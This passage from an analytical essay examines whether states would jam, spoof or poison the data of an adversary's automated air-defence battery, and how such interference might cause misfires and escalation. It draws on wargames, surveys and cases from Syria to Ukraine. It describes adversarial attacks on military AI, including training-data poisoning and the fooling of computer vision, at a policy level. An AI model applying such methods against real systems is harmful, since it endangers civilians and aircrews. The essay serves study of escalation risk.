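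A may not understand the threat. Schelling did not expect governments to advertise that they were prone to disastrous errors, but he thought the danger was obvious in a nuclear crisis. The danger of deceiving a particular battery is much less obvious. Perhaps only a few engineers know how badly its software handles strange signals, and B will have told its own public and the airlines that the battery is reliable. Experts at the workshop behind Kunertova's report preferred electronic warfare to physical strikes in response to an imagined drone attack, so they evidently did not regard interference as especially dangerous.

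Even leaders who know of the risk may underestimate it. Johnson describes an "illusion of control", in which leaders overestimate their ability to steer events. He also describes a tendency to see adversaries as more centralised and disciplined than they are. A's leaders might believe that their specialists can adjust the interference precisely and that B's crew will stop the battery in time. Johnson concludes that AI makes brinkmanship too risky to be worth any bargaining advantage, but he admits that arguments about nuclear escalation, including his own, are mostly deductive because there is so little evidence.

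A may also escape the harm. When Schelling's boat tips over, both people drown, but a deceived battery may hit a neutral airliner or one of B's own aircraft. If nobody discovers the interference, B takes the blame for firing. A suffers only if the missile hits A's forces, somebody traces the interference to A, or the incident leads to a wider conflict. A has less to lose if its aircraft are uncrewed. If A wanted to provoke B into firing first, the launch achieves that.

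For the battery to deter interference, the risk must be much higher when A interferes than when it does not, so A needs some reassurance that the battery will not fire if A leaves its sensors alone. If the battery is so erratic that A thinks it might shoot down routine patrols anyway, leaving the sensors alone does little to protect A's pilots, and A might even blind the battery to keep them safe.

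A can exploit the shared risk too. Schelling suggested that Soviet "mischief", such as jamming radars, might be an attempt to intimidate the United States by creating a risk of war. A could likewise jam the radar and leave B to worry about what its own battery might do. B could end the danger by taking the battery out of automatic mode, which might be what A wanted.

### The owner's dilemma

B has good reasons to fear its own weapon. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, points out that a state cannot be certain when its autonomous weapons might fire first, because they might malfunction or follow a strategy that their commanders did not foresee.

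Schelling compared this kind of problem to a watchdog. A dog that is quick to bite trespassers may also be quick to bite innocent visitors. In his simple model, the owner gains 1 if the threat works and loses *Y* if it goes off by mistake. If *p* is the chance of a mistake when nobody has done anything wrong, the threat is worth making only if

(1 − *p*) − *pY* > 0, or *p* < 1/(1 + *Y*).

Suppose B would lose 50 times as much from a wrongful shot as it gains from deterring A. It can then accept a chance of just under 2 per cent that the battery fires wrongly when nobody is interfering. If interference makes a wrongful shot ten times as likely, B can tolerate a battery that fires wrongly in almost 20 per cent of attacks. If interference only doubles the chance, B can tolerate only about 4 per cent, which may not be enough to deter A. B needs a battery that is dangerous to deceive but otherwise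 very safe, which may be hard to build because the same software produces both kinds of error.

Horowitz (2026) argues that nuclear-armed states are less likely to use AI in ways that risk escalation at machine speed if they are confident that their forces could survive a first strike and retaliate. If he is right, the automated systems that attackers have most reason to fear will tend to belong to states that lack this confidence, and their governments may also react most violently.

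A responsible owner would want the battery to hold fire, or hand control to its crew, when its sensing looked wrong. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law has published a broader proposal for military "circuit breakers", which would temporarily restrict AI-driven operations at signs of dangerous escalation. They resemble the circuit breakers that stock markets introduced after the 2010 flash crash to pause trading in individual stocks when their prices move too violently.

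Weapons that stop firing when they are jammed, or when a circuit breaker trips, would prevent some terrible mistakes. But if an attacker only wants to fly past an air-defense battery, it could jam the battery to get through. If it can imitate the signs that trip the circuit breaker, it can also switch the weapon off from a distance. Schelling saw the same difficulty in nuclear threats, where too much safety "may degrade the threat".

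B has to decide both what the battery does and how much to tell A:

| | B tells A | B keeps it secret |
|---|---|---|
| The battery holds fire when its sensing looks wrong | Fewer accidents, but jamming becomes a cheap way to silence it | Fewer accidents, and A may stay away until it tries jamming and learns the truth |
| The battery keeps firing | A has a reason to stay away, but B has admitted in advance that it is endangering airliners | Accidents are likely, and A has had no warning |

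Keeping a safe design secret looks like B's best option, but A's first attempt may reveal the design. While it stays secret, B also couldn't use it to reassure airlines or neighbouring states.

The dilemma is less severe for deception than for jamming. The battery can hold fire only if there is a sign that its sensing has gone wrong, and a good deception leaves the picture looking normal. So even if B announces that the battery holds fire when jammed, A still has reason to worry about what it will do when deceived. The announcement might therefore lead A to choose jamming over deception. B would then lose its air defence for a while, but might prefer that to shooting down an airliner.

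### Can the owner have both safety and deterrence?

B could announce that the battery is in automatic mode and that interference might cause it to fire, while keeping its software design secret. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) suggests that sharing information about AI-enabled systems could make inadvertent conflict less likely. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes a forum for this, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement.

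Sacks thinks revealing a new autonomous weapon may deter more than hiding it, because rivals will assume its owner has something better in reserve. He imagines a naval blockade by autonomous weapons that fire on any foreign vessel that comes too close. He considers the situation most stable when the weapons behave predictably and the approaching side knows it; if neither is true, both sides have to guess what the weapons will do.

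That is good advice for stopping ships, but it is harder to apply to deception. If A knows exactly what makes the battery fire, it also knows what to imitate or avoid. Leys argues that a perfectly predictable autonomous weapon would be vulnerable to a more adaptable one. B also can't easily prove that deceiving its battery is dangerous. A live-fire exercise can show that the battery hits its targets, but demonstrating how it reacts to false signals might teach A how to deceive it. Without that demonstration, A has to rely on B's claims, which B has an incentive to exaggerate.

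B could instead make interference less useful by having backup systems that its forces have practised using, as Kunertova recommends. If B had a different type of sensor and a crew trained to switch to it, the battery could stop firing automatically without leaving the coast undefended. A might then hold back because jamming would achieve little, rather than because B's reaction was unpredictable. This may be the most dependable form of restraint.

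B could also require an officer to approve every shot. This could prevent many mistakes if the officer had enough time and an independent source of information. A would still have much to fear, however, because it would not know how B's officers would respond to a raid that looked real. Schelling's argument applies to people as well as machines, because he thought that even orderly governments make decisions imperfectly in a crisis. The result may depend on who is present, which studies are ready, and whether the person with delegated authority judges the situation as the country's leaders would.

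But approval takes time, and B chose automatic mode because A's missiles would arrive within moments. Requiring approval also gives A more reason to test whether B will back down. Schelling noted that the more automatic a threat is, the less an opponent gains by waiting to see whether the side making it will back down.

The officer may not have an independent view of events either. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* warns that automation bias can weaken people's ability to operate such systems responsibly. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, note that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover software that recommends targets or ranks a commander's options. A could deceive that software, and a person would still give the order to fire. If the shot brought down an airliner, the airliner's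 government would find it harder to accept that it was an accident, because an officer had approved it.

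## The case that states will attack anyway

The battery may shoot down A's pilots if they fly towards the coast while it is working normally, and that is a more immediate worry for them than what B's officers might believe. Interfering with its sensors would probably bring more of them home, and there may be no airliner nearby. People who expect states to attack think most commanders would accept the risks of interfering to protect their pilots, at least once a war has begun or looks close.

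### Sensors are an early target

An air force that wants to fly over enemy territory usually starts with the enemy's radars, because every later mission is safer without them. The air campaign against Iraq in 1991 opened with American helicopters destroying two early-warning radar sites, which left a gap in radar coverage for the aircraft behind them to fly through. Jamming or deceiving a radar fits easily into such a plan, so planners may never treat it as a separate decision.

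Suppose A wants to send 20 single-seat aircraft past the battery. It expects to lose four without interference and one with it, but its planners see a one-in-fifty chance that the interference will make the battery hit an airliner with 150 people aboard. On average, interfering saves three pilots and kills three passengers. A's commander is unlikely to weigh these deaths equally. Without interference, some of his own pilots will almost certainly die. The passengers are strangers who will probably be fine even if he interferes, and if they are killed, B's battery will have fired the missile.

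During a tense but peaceful patrol, B isn't shooting at anybody, so interfering with its sensing saves no pilots. The military incentive to interfere is much stronger for a state that already plans to use force.

### The capability/vulnerability paradox

In *Digitally-Enabled Warfare* (2016), the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider describes a "capability/vulnerability paradox". Digital networks make an army more effective, but the more it depends on them, the more an enemy gains by disabling them. The most advanced forces may therefore also be the most tempting to attack.

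One of her examples is the SA-3, a Soviet-designed anti-aircraft missile. The original analog radar's display is hard to read, and its crew need a lot of training. A digital upgrade gives the crew a clear picture, accepts targets from other sensors and automatically counters some jamming and spoofing. The advertised chance of destroying a target rises from 50 per cent to between 72 and 99 per cent. But the upgrade also adds software, a network connection and hardware that often comes from outside suppliers, all of which an enemy might attack. And because the crew no longer need to understand how the radar works, they may lose the ability to notice a deception and override it.

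Schneider argues that this gives both sides a reason to move first in a crisis. The weaker state expects to lose unless it can cripple the stronger one's networks. The stronger state knows this and may attack early to protect its networks. She compares this dependence on networks to Japan's dependence on oil before the Second World War. Engines had made Japan's navy powerful but reliant on imported fuel, and an American embargo that threatened to immobilise it was a major reason Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

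For Schneider, the safest case is a military that uses digital systems but can still fight without them. In a later scholarly version of her argument, she says the danger depends on how much a military relies on a capability and how easily an adversary can exploit it. She warns that greater centralisation and dependence on data could make conflict more likely.

B's battery is therefore a rather weak example of the paradox if it works alone. By attacking it, A would gain a gap in one stretch of coast, which is useful but hardly a reason to start a war. If fifty batteries shared one stream of data, A could gain a great deal by corrupting it, and B would have far more to lose by waiting.

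China may be moving towards this kind of dependence. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI, 2025) reports that the Chinese military is using AI-driven wargames and predictive models to make up for its lack of combat experience, and considers the reliance on AI in command a significant risk. The South China Morning Post reported that after the 2026 war in Iran, *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, called AI a "core engine" of change in warfare and pointed to AI that identifies and tracks targets in real time. If China comes to rely on such AI, its opponents will have more to gain from attacking its sensing.

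### Data and judgment as targets

Schneider's argument applies to digital forces in general. In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), the economist Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, who also co-wrote the argument about hacking nuclear command, ask what an enemy would attack in a force that relies on AI. They divide a decision into data, prediction (filling in missing information from the data available), judgment (deciding what matters and what the goals are) and action.

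For the coastal battery, the radar echoes are the data and the label "ballistic missile" is a prediction. The judgment is mostly in the engagement rule, which somebody wrote in advance, and the launch is the action.

AI makes prediction easier, and Goldfarb and Lindsay think this makes the good data and sound judgment used with it more valuable. An enemy therefore has more reason to attack them. According to the abstract of their later article *Prediction and Judgment*, as reprinted in Mind Matters' *Study* (2022), both will tend to become "attractive targets in strategic competition".

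A can corrupt B's data, or it can change the problem B has to solve. If B's battery is excellent at recognising fast jets, A might send slow, cheap drones instead. It might also try to turn B's allies or public against the war, which carries no risk that a machine will fire at the wrong target.

Goldfarb and Lindsay consider automation risky when the goal is clear but the data are poor, because a weapon may then fire on civilians or its own side with high confidence. A perception attack can put the battery in this position by degrading the data its engagement rule depends on while leaving the rule as precise as before.

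But they question the common prediction that war will escalate at machine speed. They expect AI to make wars longer, less decisive and more controversial, partly because enemies will target the people and organisations that guide the machines. Their argument is good support for the claim that states will attack automated sensing, but much weaker support for the fear that such attacks will quickly get out of hand. It is based on economics rather than a study of actual attacks.

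### An opportunity that may not last

Even an attacker that would rather wait may worry that the software flaw it relies on will be discovered first. Vignard cites an average life of ten months for such flaws. As a rough estimate, if the chance of discovery is the same every month, an exploit with that average life has about a 55 per cent chance of surviving six months. A state that expects war within the year may therefore prefer to use it now.

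Using an exploit can also reveal it, so a state has a reason to save it for something important. The risk that it will expire is therefore a good reason to attack only in a crisis, when the stakes are already high and B's technicians may be checking their systems.

Poisoning training data is different because the attacker has to act before the owner trains the system, perhaps years before any crisis. Officials therefore approve the operation in calm conditions, when an accidental war seems remote. By the time the risk is obvious, B's weapon is already compromised, and fear of how the battery will react comes too late to deter the attack. A's new leaders may not know about the poisoning, and may have no way to remove it without confessing.

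Other attacks may soon need less preparation. According to a Chinese article summarised by Chinascope, a website that follows Chinese media, older electronic-warfare systems may take hours to analyse an unfamiliar radar signal, while AI systems can do it in seconds. The AI could also generate realistic false targets to mislead radars and guidance systems. If this works as well as the article claims, losing one method of attack matters less because the attacker can develop another during the battle. But the attacker's commanders will also have less time to consider how the target might react.

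### Milder than a bomb and easier to deny

Leaders may choose interference because it looks like the cautious option. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, President Trump called off air strikes at the last moment. US Cyber Command reportedly attacked Iranian military computers instead, including some that controlled missile launchers. Iran said the attack had failed. The cyberattack gave the White House a way to respond without killing anyone, and no war followed.

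*The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) calls this kind of effect "pressure release". But it argues that the danger of cyber operations depends on the political situation. The "inversion" in the title is the possibility that something that calms rivals in ordinary times makes them more likely to strike when war looks near. An official who has seen many harmless intrusions in peacetime may therefore worry too little about one in a crisis.

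Experts do not regard all interference as mild, either. In Kunertova's workshop, the participants who preferred electronic warfare to physical strikes ranked cyber operations below both. This was one workshop with one scenario, but it suggests that a government might readily jam a radar but hesitate to hack it.

Secrecy can also make leaders bolder. In *Tomorrow's Technology in Today's War*, Konaev (2023) reports an argument that automation could make cyber operations stealthier, and attackers more willing to try them, because victims would find it harder to tell who was responsible. She also describes a worry that leaders will take more risks when they can send machines instead of people. But other researchers she cites expect the loss of a machine to provoke less retaliation than the loss of a person, so the net effect is uncertain.

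Deniability helps A most if the attack causes no major incident. If the battery misses two aircraft, B may never look for a cause, but if it shoots down an airliner, investigators will examine every part of the battery and several governments will want to know who interfered.

### Planners may not see the danger

These incentives depend on A comparing the advantage with the risk. Barry Posen's *Inadvertent Escalation* is more troubling because it suggests that the people planning an attack may never make that comparison. In a war in Europe, NATO would have needed to attack Soviet radars and command posts to get its aircraft past Soviet air defences. This would have seemed like ordinary conventional warfare to the pilots, but it could also have weakened Moscow's ability to detect a nuclear attack.

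Posen gave reasons to expect such mistakes. Armed forces tend to like offensive plans because these let them choose when and where to fight. Civilian leaders often don't know the plans in enough detail to object. Once fighting starts, both sides have little reliable information about the damage or how the enemy interprets it.

Automated sensing may add to the confusion, because each group of specialists on A's side could do a careful job and still miss the danger. A's electronic-warfare officers may know the radar well but not the software that labels its tracks, while its hackers may know the software but not the local airline schedule. If the exploit is secret, the few people who know about it may not include anyone who studies how B's government behaves in a crisis.

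Planners do sometimes foresee these risks. Lawyers review targets, and an airliner near a missile battery is an obvious problem. Indirect effects, such as a false track reaching a nuclear warning centre, are much easier to miss.

### What American and Chinese sources recommend

Chinese military writers discuss an enemy's AI as a target. According to Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025), the PLA trains for "counter-AI warfare" against an opponent's data, algorithms and computing power. A May 2025 article in *PLA Daily* recommended attacking all three together. The methods range from disguising vehicles and corrupting data to striking data centres.

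Defense One describes a Chinese exercise at Zhurihe, in the Gobi Desert, in which the Red Force set out decoy guns and false signs of troops to get the Blue Force to shoot. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting misidentified them as real units, and Blue opened fire. The shots revealed where Blue's guns were, and by the time the organisers stopped the exercise, Red had destroyed more than half of Blue's fire units.

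The story is limited evidence because it describes one part of an army beating another in an exercise, and military newspapers tend to favour stories about clever commanders. Articles in *PLA Daily* are also not orders. On the human side, the sources that Defense One cites worry mainly that Chinese commanders will trust their own AI too much, and they want officers to practise spotting and overriding bad advice. This practice could make Chinese forces harder to deceive, but it would not by itself make them more hesitant to deceive others.

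In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues that the United States should secretly poison the training data of adversaries' military AI. He thinks covert-action law would allow this in peacetime, with a presidential finding and notice to Congress. This is his personal opinion, not US policy.

Conti hopes to gain an advantage "without direct confrontation or overt escalation". Yet he lists misfires among the useful effects of poisoning because they make the enemy less effective. He also concedes that a misfire could cause physical destruction, and that the adversary might blame the United States if civilians died. He wants planners to limit the corruption to clearly defined military situations. This precaution is sensible, but it assumes they can predict which situations a learning system will recognise. Conti himself says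 that poisoned models may behave unpredictably.

An opinion article in C4ISRNET, *US must develop measures to counter Chinese artificial intelligence* (2025), calls for a doctrine of countermeasures, from polluting language models to damaging computer hardware with radio-frequency weapons. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* more modestly recommends that the United States invest in deceiving and evading China's surveillance, especially at sea and in space, while talking to Beijing about reducing the risk of miscalculation. Deception and talks are compatible, but a Chinese official who reads about both may well pay more attention to the deception.

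Confusion can make an army shoot its own soldiers. *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning* (Waltzman and Szayna, 2019) describes a hypothetical battle in which an enemy fools an American tank brigade's computer vision into mistaking grenade flashes for cannon fire. The brigade loses six soldiers, five tanks and five fighting vehicles to friendly fire. The scenario is based on a real battle in which people made a similar mistake without computer vision. The paper also mentions an experiment in which rotating a revolver in a scene made a vision system mistake it for a mousetrap.

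### Syria, 2007

Writers can recommend attacks that governments would never approve, so what states have done also matters. On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft flew into Syria and destroyed a building that Israel and the United States later identified as a nuclear reactor. Schneider notes that Syria's "fairly competent" air defences did not react, and that later reports suggested Israel had "perhaps" used a cyber attack to shut them down. Other accounts describe jamming or a combination of methods. Israel first publicly admitted to the raid in 2018, but it has not confirmed how its aircraft got through.

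Israel could have expected Syria to retaliate, but mainly for the bombing, since blinding a radar was a small provocation compared with destroying a reactor. Blinding the radar also probably made the raid safer, because Syrian missile crews could not see the aircraft to shoot at them. Israel said almost nothing in public afterwards, which made it easier for Syria's leaders not to respond, and they did not strike back.

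If the reports are right, the Israeli case is good evidence that a state will interfere with air defences when it has already decided to bomb. Israel did not have to decide whether the interference alone was worth risking a war.

### Iran's captured drone, 2011

In December 2011, Iran displayed an American RQ-170, a secret stealth surveillance drone, in surprisingly good condition. An Iranian engineer told the *Christian Science Monitor* that specialists had jammed the drone's control link, forcing it onto autopilot, and then fed it false satellite-navigation signals so that it landed in Iran instead of at its base in Afghanistan. American officials said the drone had malfunctioned.

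Nobody outside the two governments can settle this. Researchers at the University of Texas took control of a small civilian drone with false navigation signals in 2012, so the method works in principle. But military receivers can use encrypted signals, which are much harder to imitate. A drone that lost its link and came down on its own might also have landed fairly intact.

If the claim is true, Iran took little risk, because the drone was unarmed and over Iranian territory, and Washington would have found it awkward to complain about losing a spy aircraft there. President Obama asked for it back, but Iran refused and later built drones that looked very much like it.

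### Jamming in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine offers far more evidence. Russia and Ukraine both jam the radio links that pilots use to steer drones and the satellite signals that many weapons use to navigate. They also send false navigation signals. American Excalibur artillery shells were very accurate when they first arrived, but they missed so often under Russian jamming that Ukraine largely stopped firing them.

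Engineers on both sides have responded with drones that depend less on the radio link. On some, an operator picks a target and the drone's software tracks it through the final approach, even if the link fails. Jamming the link no longer stops such a drone, so defenders also try to fool its camera. In 2023, for example, Russian crews laid car tyres across the wings of parked bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that the tyres made it harder for image-recognition software to identify an aircraft. It is unknown how many hits the tyres prevented.

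Most of these drones are not autonomous weapons, because a person still picks the target. Outsiders also struggle to tell how common the more advanced software is. Konaev warned in 2023 that no one could tell from public evidence whether the armies were using AI on a few occasions or widely.

Both armies in this war have good reason to expect that jamming will save their own troops. Neither has treated it as a reason to widen the war, which is unsurprising because they already kill each other's soldiers every day. But jamming has changed the weapons. A drone that needs a pilot is useless when its link fails, so each successful attack on the link gives the drone's owner more reason to let drones choose targets themselves. Jamming therefore encourages the development of weapons whose reactions will be harder to predict.

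Interference can also send a weapon to the wrong country. In August 2025, a Ukrainian drone crashed in a field in Estonia, a NATO member. Estonian officials suspected that Russian jamming had pushed it off course on its way to a target in Russia. Russia could have foreseen that some drones would stray, but not where each one would land. Estonia did not respond with force, but the crash hurt nobody, and a crash into an apartment block would have tested its restraint more.

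### Strikes on Russian early-warning radars, 2024

In late May 2024, Ukrainian drones attacked two stations in Russia's early-warning network, one at Armavir in the south and one near Orsk, well over a thousand kilometres from Ukraine. Satellite images showed damage at Armavir, but the result at Orsk is less clear. Like jamming or deception, these physical strikes were meant to leave Russia with less information.

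A Ukrainian official told the *Washington Post* that the radars helped Russia monitor Ukrainian missiles and drones. Some outside experts doubted that the radars were much use for this, since they search for distant ballistic missiles and cannot see low-flying drones beyond the horizon. American officials were alarmed because Russia might have concluded that somebody was weakening its nuclear deterrent.

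Russia's published nuclear policy already listed attacks on facilities needed for a nuclear response among the conditions that might lead it to use nuclear weapons. Ukraine attacked Russia's warning sensors anyway, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. This is the clearest public case of a state damaging a nuclear power's warning sensors despite a stated threat.

Ukraine's attacks on Russian radars are weaker evidence about what a nuclear-armed state would do, because Russia had little reason to fear a Ukrainian first strike. Ukraine was also fighting for its survival against a country that was bombing it daily. A government with more to lose from escalation might well have decided not to attack the radars.

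### Iran and Venezuela, 2025 and 2026

Israel began its air war against Iran in June 2025 by attacking air defences and missile launchers. It used drones in these attacks, and says its agents had smuggled some of them into Iran. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel over the following days. But the opening attacks also killed senior commanders and hit nuclear sites, so it's impossible to say how much of the retaliation, if any, was a response to the attacks on air-defence radars.

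In January 2026, US forces flew into Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the US cyber and space commands had helped create a path for the aircraft and that other forces had used weapons to disable air defences. He did not say what the cyber units had done, so it is unclear whether they blinded any radar. The Venezuelans hit one American aircraft, which could still fly, and did not mount a major counterattack.

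In both cases, as in Syria, the attacker had decided to use force before it interfered with any sensors. Planners who have accepted the risk of bombing a country are unlikely to stop because one of its batteries might behave strangely. They would also expect the battery crews to shoot if nobody interfered with their sensors.

### What the record leaves out

A is in a different position if it wants to interfere with B's battery during a crisis, before anyone has fired. The best-known cases involve crewed air defences, an unarmed drone, or weapons whose human operators had already picked the target, and hardly any involve an autonomous weapon. Attacks on the AI inside such weapons are even harder to judge. *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025), from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, acknowledges that researchers have mostly demonstrated these attacks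 in laboratories, with complete control over the data and access to the AI's inner workings.

Secrecy makes attacks hard to count. A government may hide a successful intrusion so that it can reuse the method, or claim one that never happened. Restraint is even harder to count, because officials seldom announce that they decided against an attack.

Libya in 2011 is a rare exception. The *New York Times* reported that year that American officials had considered breaking into the country's air-defence network at the start of the NATO-led air campaign, to stop its radars from warning the missile batteries. They chose conventional weapons instead because they worried that Russia or China might follow the precedent and were unsure whether the president could order the attack without informing Congress. The main reasons reported did not include fear of what the Libyan batteries might do in response.

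## The case that the escalation risk is overrated

On the third view, the Americans who planned the Libyan campaign had little reason to worry about how the batteries might react. A deceived battery may fire at the wrong target, but somebody still has to decide to go to war over it. People who hold this view think governments judge an attack by what it hit, how much damage it did and whether anyone died, and that tampering with a machine is usually a minor offence by those standards.

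*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) reports that studies of real incidents, surveys and simulations have found little correlation between cyberattacks and escalation, in peacetime or in war. But most cyber operations don't involve a weapon that might fire by itself.

*Wargame of Drones* (2022), by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, describes two incidents from 2015 that come closer. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet. Russia then bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria, though it did not attack Turkey itself. President Trump drew the same distinction in 2019 after Iran shot down the American surveillance drone. "We had nobody in the drone," he said, adding that a crew would have made a big difference.

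### Thresholds set by effects and by means

Two accounts could explain why one attack provokes a stronger response than another. On an *effects-based* account, whether an attack crosses an escalation threshold depends on the harm it does, regardless of the weapon. On a *means-based* account, the kind of weapon matters in itself, so nuclear, conventional and cyber attacks can cross different thresholds even when they do the same harm.

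Suppose state A disables state B's coastal radar for an hour. It could jam the radar, switch it off with hidden software or damage it with a missile that hurts nobody. If B cares only about effects, it should respond the same way in each case, because it has lost the same hour of coverage. If B also cares about means, it will probably object more to the missile.

Both accounts suggest that an hour of harmless jamming is unlikely to start a war. They differ on jamming that leads the battery to shoot down an airliner. If only effects matter, B or the airliner's government should be as angry as if A had fired the missile itself. If means matter too, A may get some leniency because it only sent a signal.

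### Support for retaliation after a cyberattack

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, who also described the capability/vulnerability paradox, tested the two accounts in *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019). Strategists use "firebreak" to mean a boundary between kinds of weapon that leaders are reluctant to cross. According to *Responding to Uncertainty*, a later paper on the same question, Kreps and Schneider found that the public is less likely to support retaliation for a cyber operation than for a physical attack with the same effects.

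Their own summary for the politics website Good Authority gives figures from what appears to be the same experiment. They recruited almost 1,100 US citizens through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. Each person read about an attack on critical American infrastructure. Some read about a cyberattack, others about airstrikes or a nuclear attack, and the consequences also varied in severity. When the attack killed thousands of Americans, support for retaliatory airstrikes was as follows:

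| How the attackers killed thousands of people | Support for airstrikes in response |
|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 42 per cent |
| Conventional attack | 55 per cent |
| Nuclear attack | 62 per cent |

If people cared only about an attack's effects, these figures should be about the same. The 13-point gap between the first two is good evidence that the means also matter. But 42 per cent is still a large share in favour of bombing another country, so a state could not count on escaping retaliation for a cyberattack that kills.

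Kreps and Schneider suggest several reasons for the leniency. People may find it hard to imagine a cyberattack that kills thousands. The attacker is harder to identify, deaths from a failed power grid or water supply might come days later, and there are no bombs or bullets to frighten anyone. Only some of this applies to a deceived air-defence battery. A's role might be hard to prove, but the airliner would crash within minutes of a visible missile launch. The public might therefore react as it would to any other missile attack, at least until somebody discovered the interference.

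In *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, Leal and Musgrave (2023) ran a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of an imagined event at once to see which ones change people's answers. They found that Americans supported retaliation in kind for cyberattacks, but were willing to go further as the economic damage and casualties mounted. Even retaliation in kind may be less reassuring than it sounds, because if A has deceived B's battery, B might respond by deceiving one of A's, and then two batteries could fire at the wrong target.

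The title of *Responding to Uncertainty* refers to "the importance of covertness", which suggests that people may respond partly to how secret an attack is. This would matter for deception, which has to be secret to work. However, none of these surveys can show how a government would act. Public opinion may push leaders towards or away from a fight, but online respondents do not have to decide what to do about a radar screen full of aircraft.

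### Shooting down a drone instead of a crew

Lin-Greenberg asked 28 people with military experience to make something closer to that decision. He divided them at random into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan an American response to a crisis. In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia shoots down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of an American ally. For four teams, the aircraft was a Predator drone. For the other three, it was a crewed MC-12, and the four people aboard died. The scenario was otherwise identical.

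None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes, while all three that lost a crew did. Seven teams is a tiny sample, but the split is unlikely to be luck. If aircraft type made no difference and three teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, the chance that they would be the three that lost a crew is only 1 in 35.

The discussions help to explain the result. People who had lost a drone made jokes about it, and one team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." An army colonel whose team had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off." Lin-Greenberg thinks anger played some part, but the teams mostly discussed practical matters such as preventing another attack, protecting America's reputation and avoiding a wider war.

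The teams that lost drones still responded. One wanted to condemn Katunia at the United Nations, threaten sanctions and send fighter escorts with future drones. It also threatened to use force if Katunia attacked again. Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated losses could provoke a stronger response, especially from a state with few drones to spare. Likewise, a state that keeps jamming the same battery may eventually face a stronger response than it did at first.

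In the wargames, the crewed aircraft differed from the drone in two ways: it had people aboard, and they died. Lin-Greenberg separated these factors in a survey of 158 US military officers, whose options ranged from doing nothing to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, the officers supported a harsher response to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of a drone, even when the pilot was rescued or captured. They apparently considered the crewed aircraft itself a more serious target.

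Military planners advise on retaliation, but political leaders usually decide, and they may be more cautious. In 1969, North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft and killed all 31 people aboard. The United States sent a large naval force to the area, but President Nixon did not order a strike. All three of Lin-Greenberg's crewed-aircraft teams recommended a stronger response than Nixon ordered, although the attack he faced was much deadlier.

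These results suggest that B would react mildly if it found that A had jammed its battery and nobody was hurt. But the comparison with a drone is imperfect, because the United States could lose a Predator and remain just as safe from attack, whereas B's battery protects people from A's missiles. B would therefore have a stronger practical reason to do something about the interference, even if its officers felt no anger.

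### The Baltic drone workshop

The Atlantic Council workshop behind Kunertova's March 2026 report dealt with weapons that use AI more directly. Policy specialists and scholars met in Washington for an off-the-record discussion, as part of a study with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist. They considered a fast and lethal attack on the Baltic region by AI-enabled drones, in numbers meant to overwhelm its defences.

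The scenario offered seven responses. Participants tended to put diplomacy and electronic warfare first, often together. Conventional strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons, such as lasers and microwaves, formed a second group. Participants thought economic sanctions would take too long to help immediately. The last option was a nuclear weapon designed to disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. Participants considered it the least likely and most escalatory response, and agreed that using it over NATO territory would be unacceptable.

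Kunertova concludes that escalation depends on the choice of target, the physical damage and the casualties, not on the use of military AI in itself. Participants considered enemy troops nearby more escalatory than an AI-powered swarm of drones. In the future she considers most plausible, AI changes how armies fight without making rivals feel more threatened, and the risk of escalation stays low. She also describes a less likely future in which "flash wars" between autonomous systems happen too fast for people to intervene.

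The workshop's emphasis on effects conflicts with Kreps and Schneider less than it seems to. Participants rejected the nuclear pulse partly because of the nuclear taboo and the danger of setting a precedent, which are objections to the means as well as to the damage. People may care a great deal whether a weapon is nuclear, somewhat whether an attack is cyber or physical, and very little whether the drone has AI in it.

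Perception attacks don't fit neatly into these categories. Kunertova notes that cyber and conventional attacks are starting to become harder to distinguish, and she asks whether poisoning an adversary's data would count as an offensive cyber operation. If NATO's members haven't settled that question, A can hardly rely on B to put the attack in a mild category.

The workshop is also the weakest of the three pieces of evidence. Kunertova does not say how many people took part or how they voted, and she cites both Kreps and Schneider's article and Lin-Greenberg's wargames in her account of the discussion, so it is not an entirely independent check on them. The scenario also began with an attack already under way. Jamming drones that are about to kill people on your own territory is obviously self-defence, but jamming a neighbour's radar before anyone has fired could look like preparation for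 an attack.

### When a deceived machine kills people

The main objection to this evidence is that it concerns harm to machines or harm by cyber means, not cases where someone deceives a machine and the machine kills people. The people in these studies also knew roughly what had happened. For example, the teams in the wargame knew that Katunia had shot down their aircraft. After a successful deception, governments might have to respond while they still believed the false information.

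If A feeds B's radar false bombers, B's leaders, unaware of the tampering, will be deciding how to respond to an air raid. An effects-based threshold offers little protection here, because B will respond to the bombing it expects.

Or suppose the deceived battery shoots down one of A's own crewed patrol aircraft. All three of Lin-Greenberg's teams recommended strikes after this kind of loss. A's top leaders may realise that their own interference caused the shot, but if the operation is secret, the officers planning the response may not. The public will see only that B has killed A's pilots. A could prevent a war by admitting what it did, but the pilots' families would then learn that A's interference led to the deaths.

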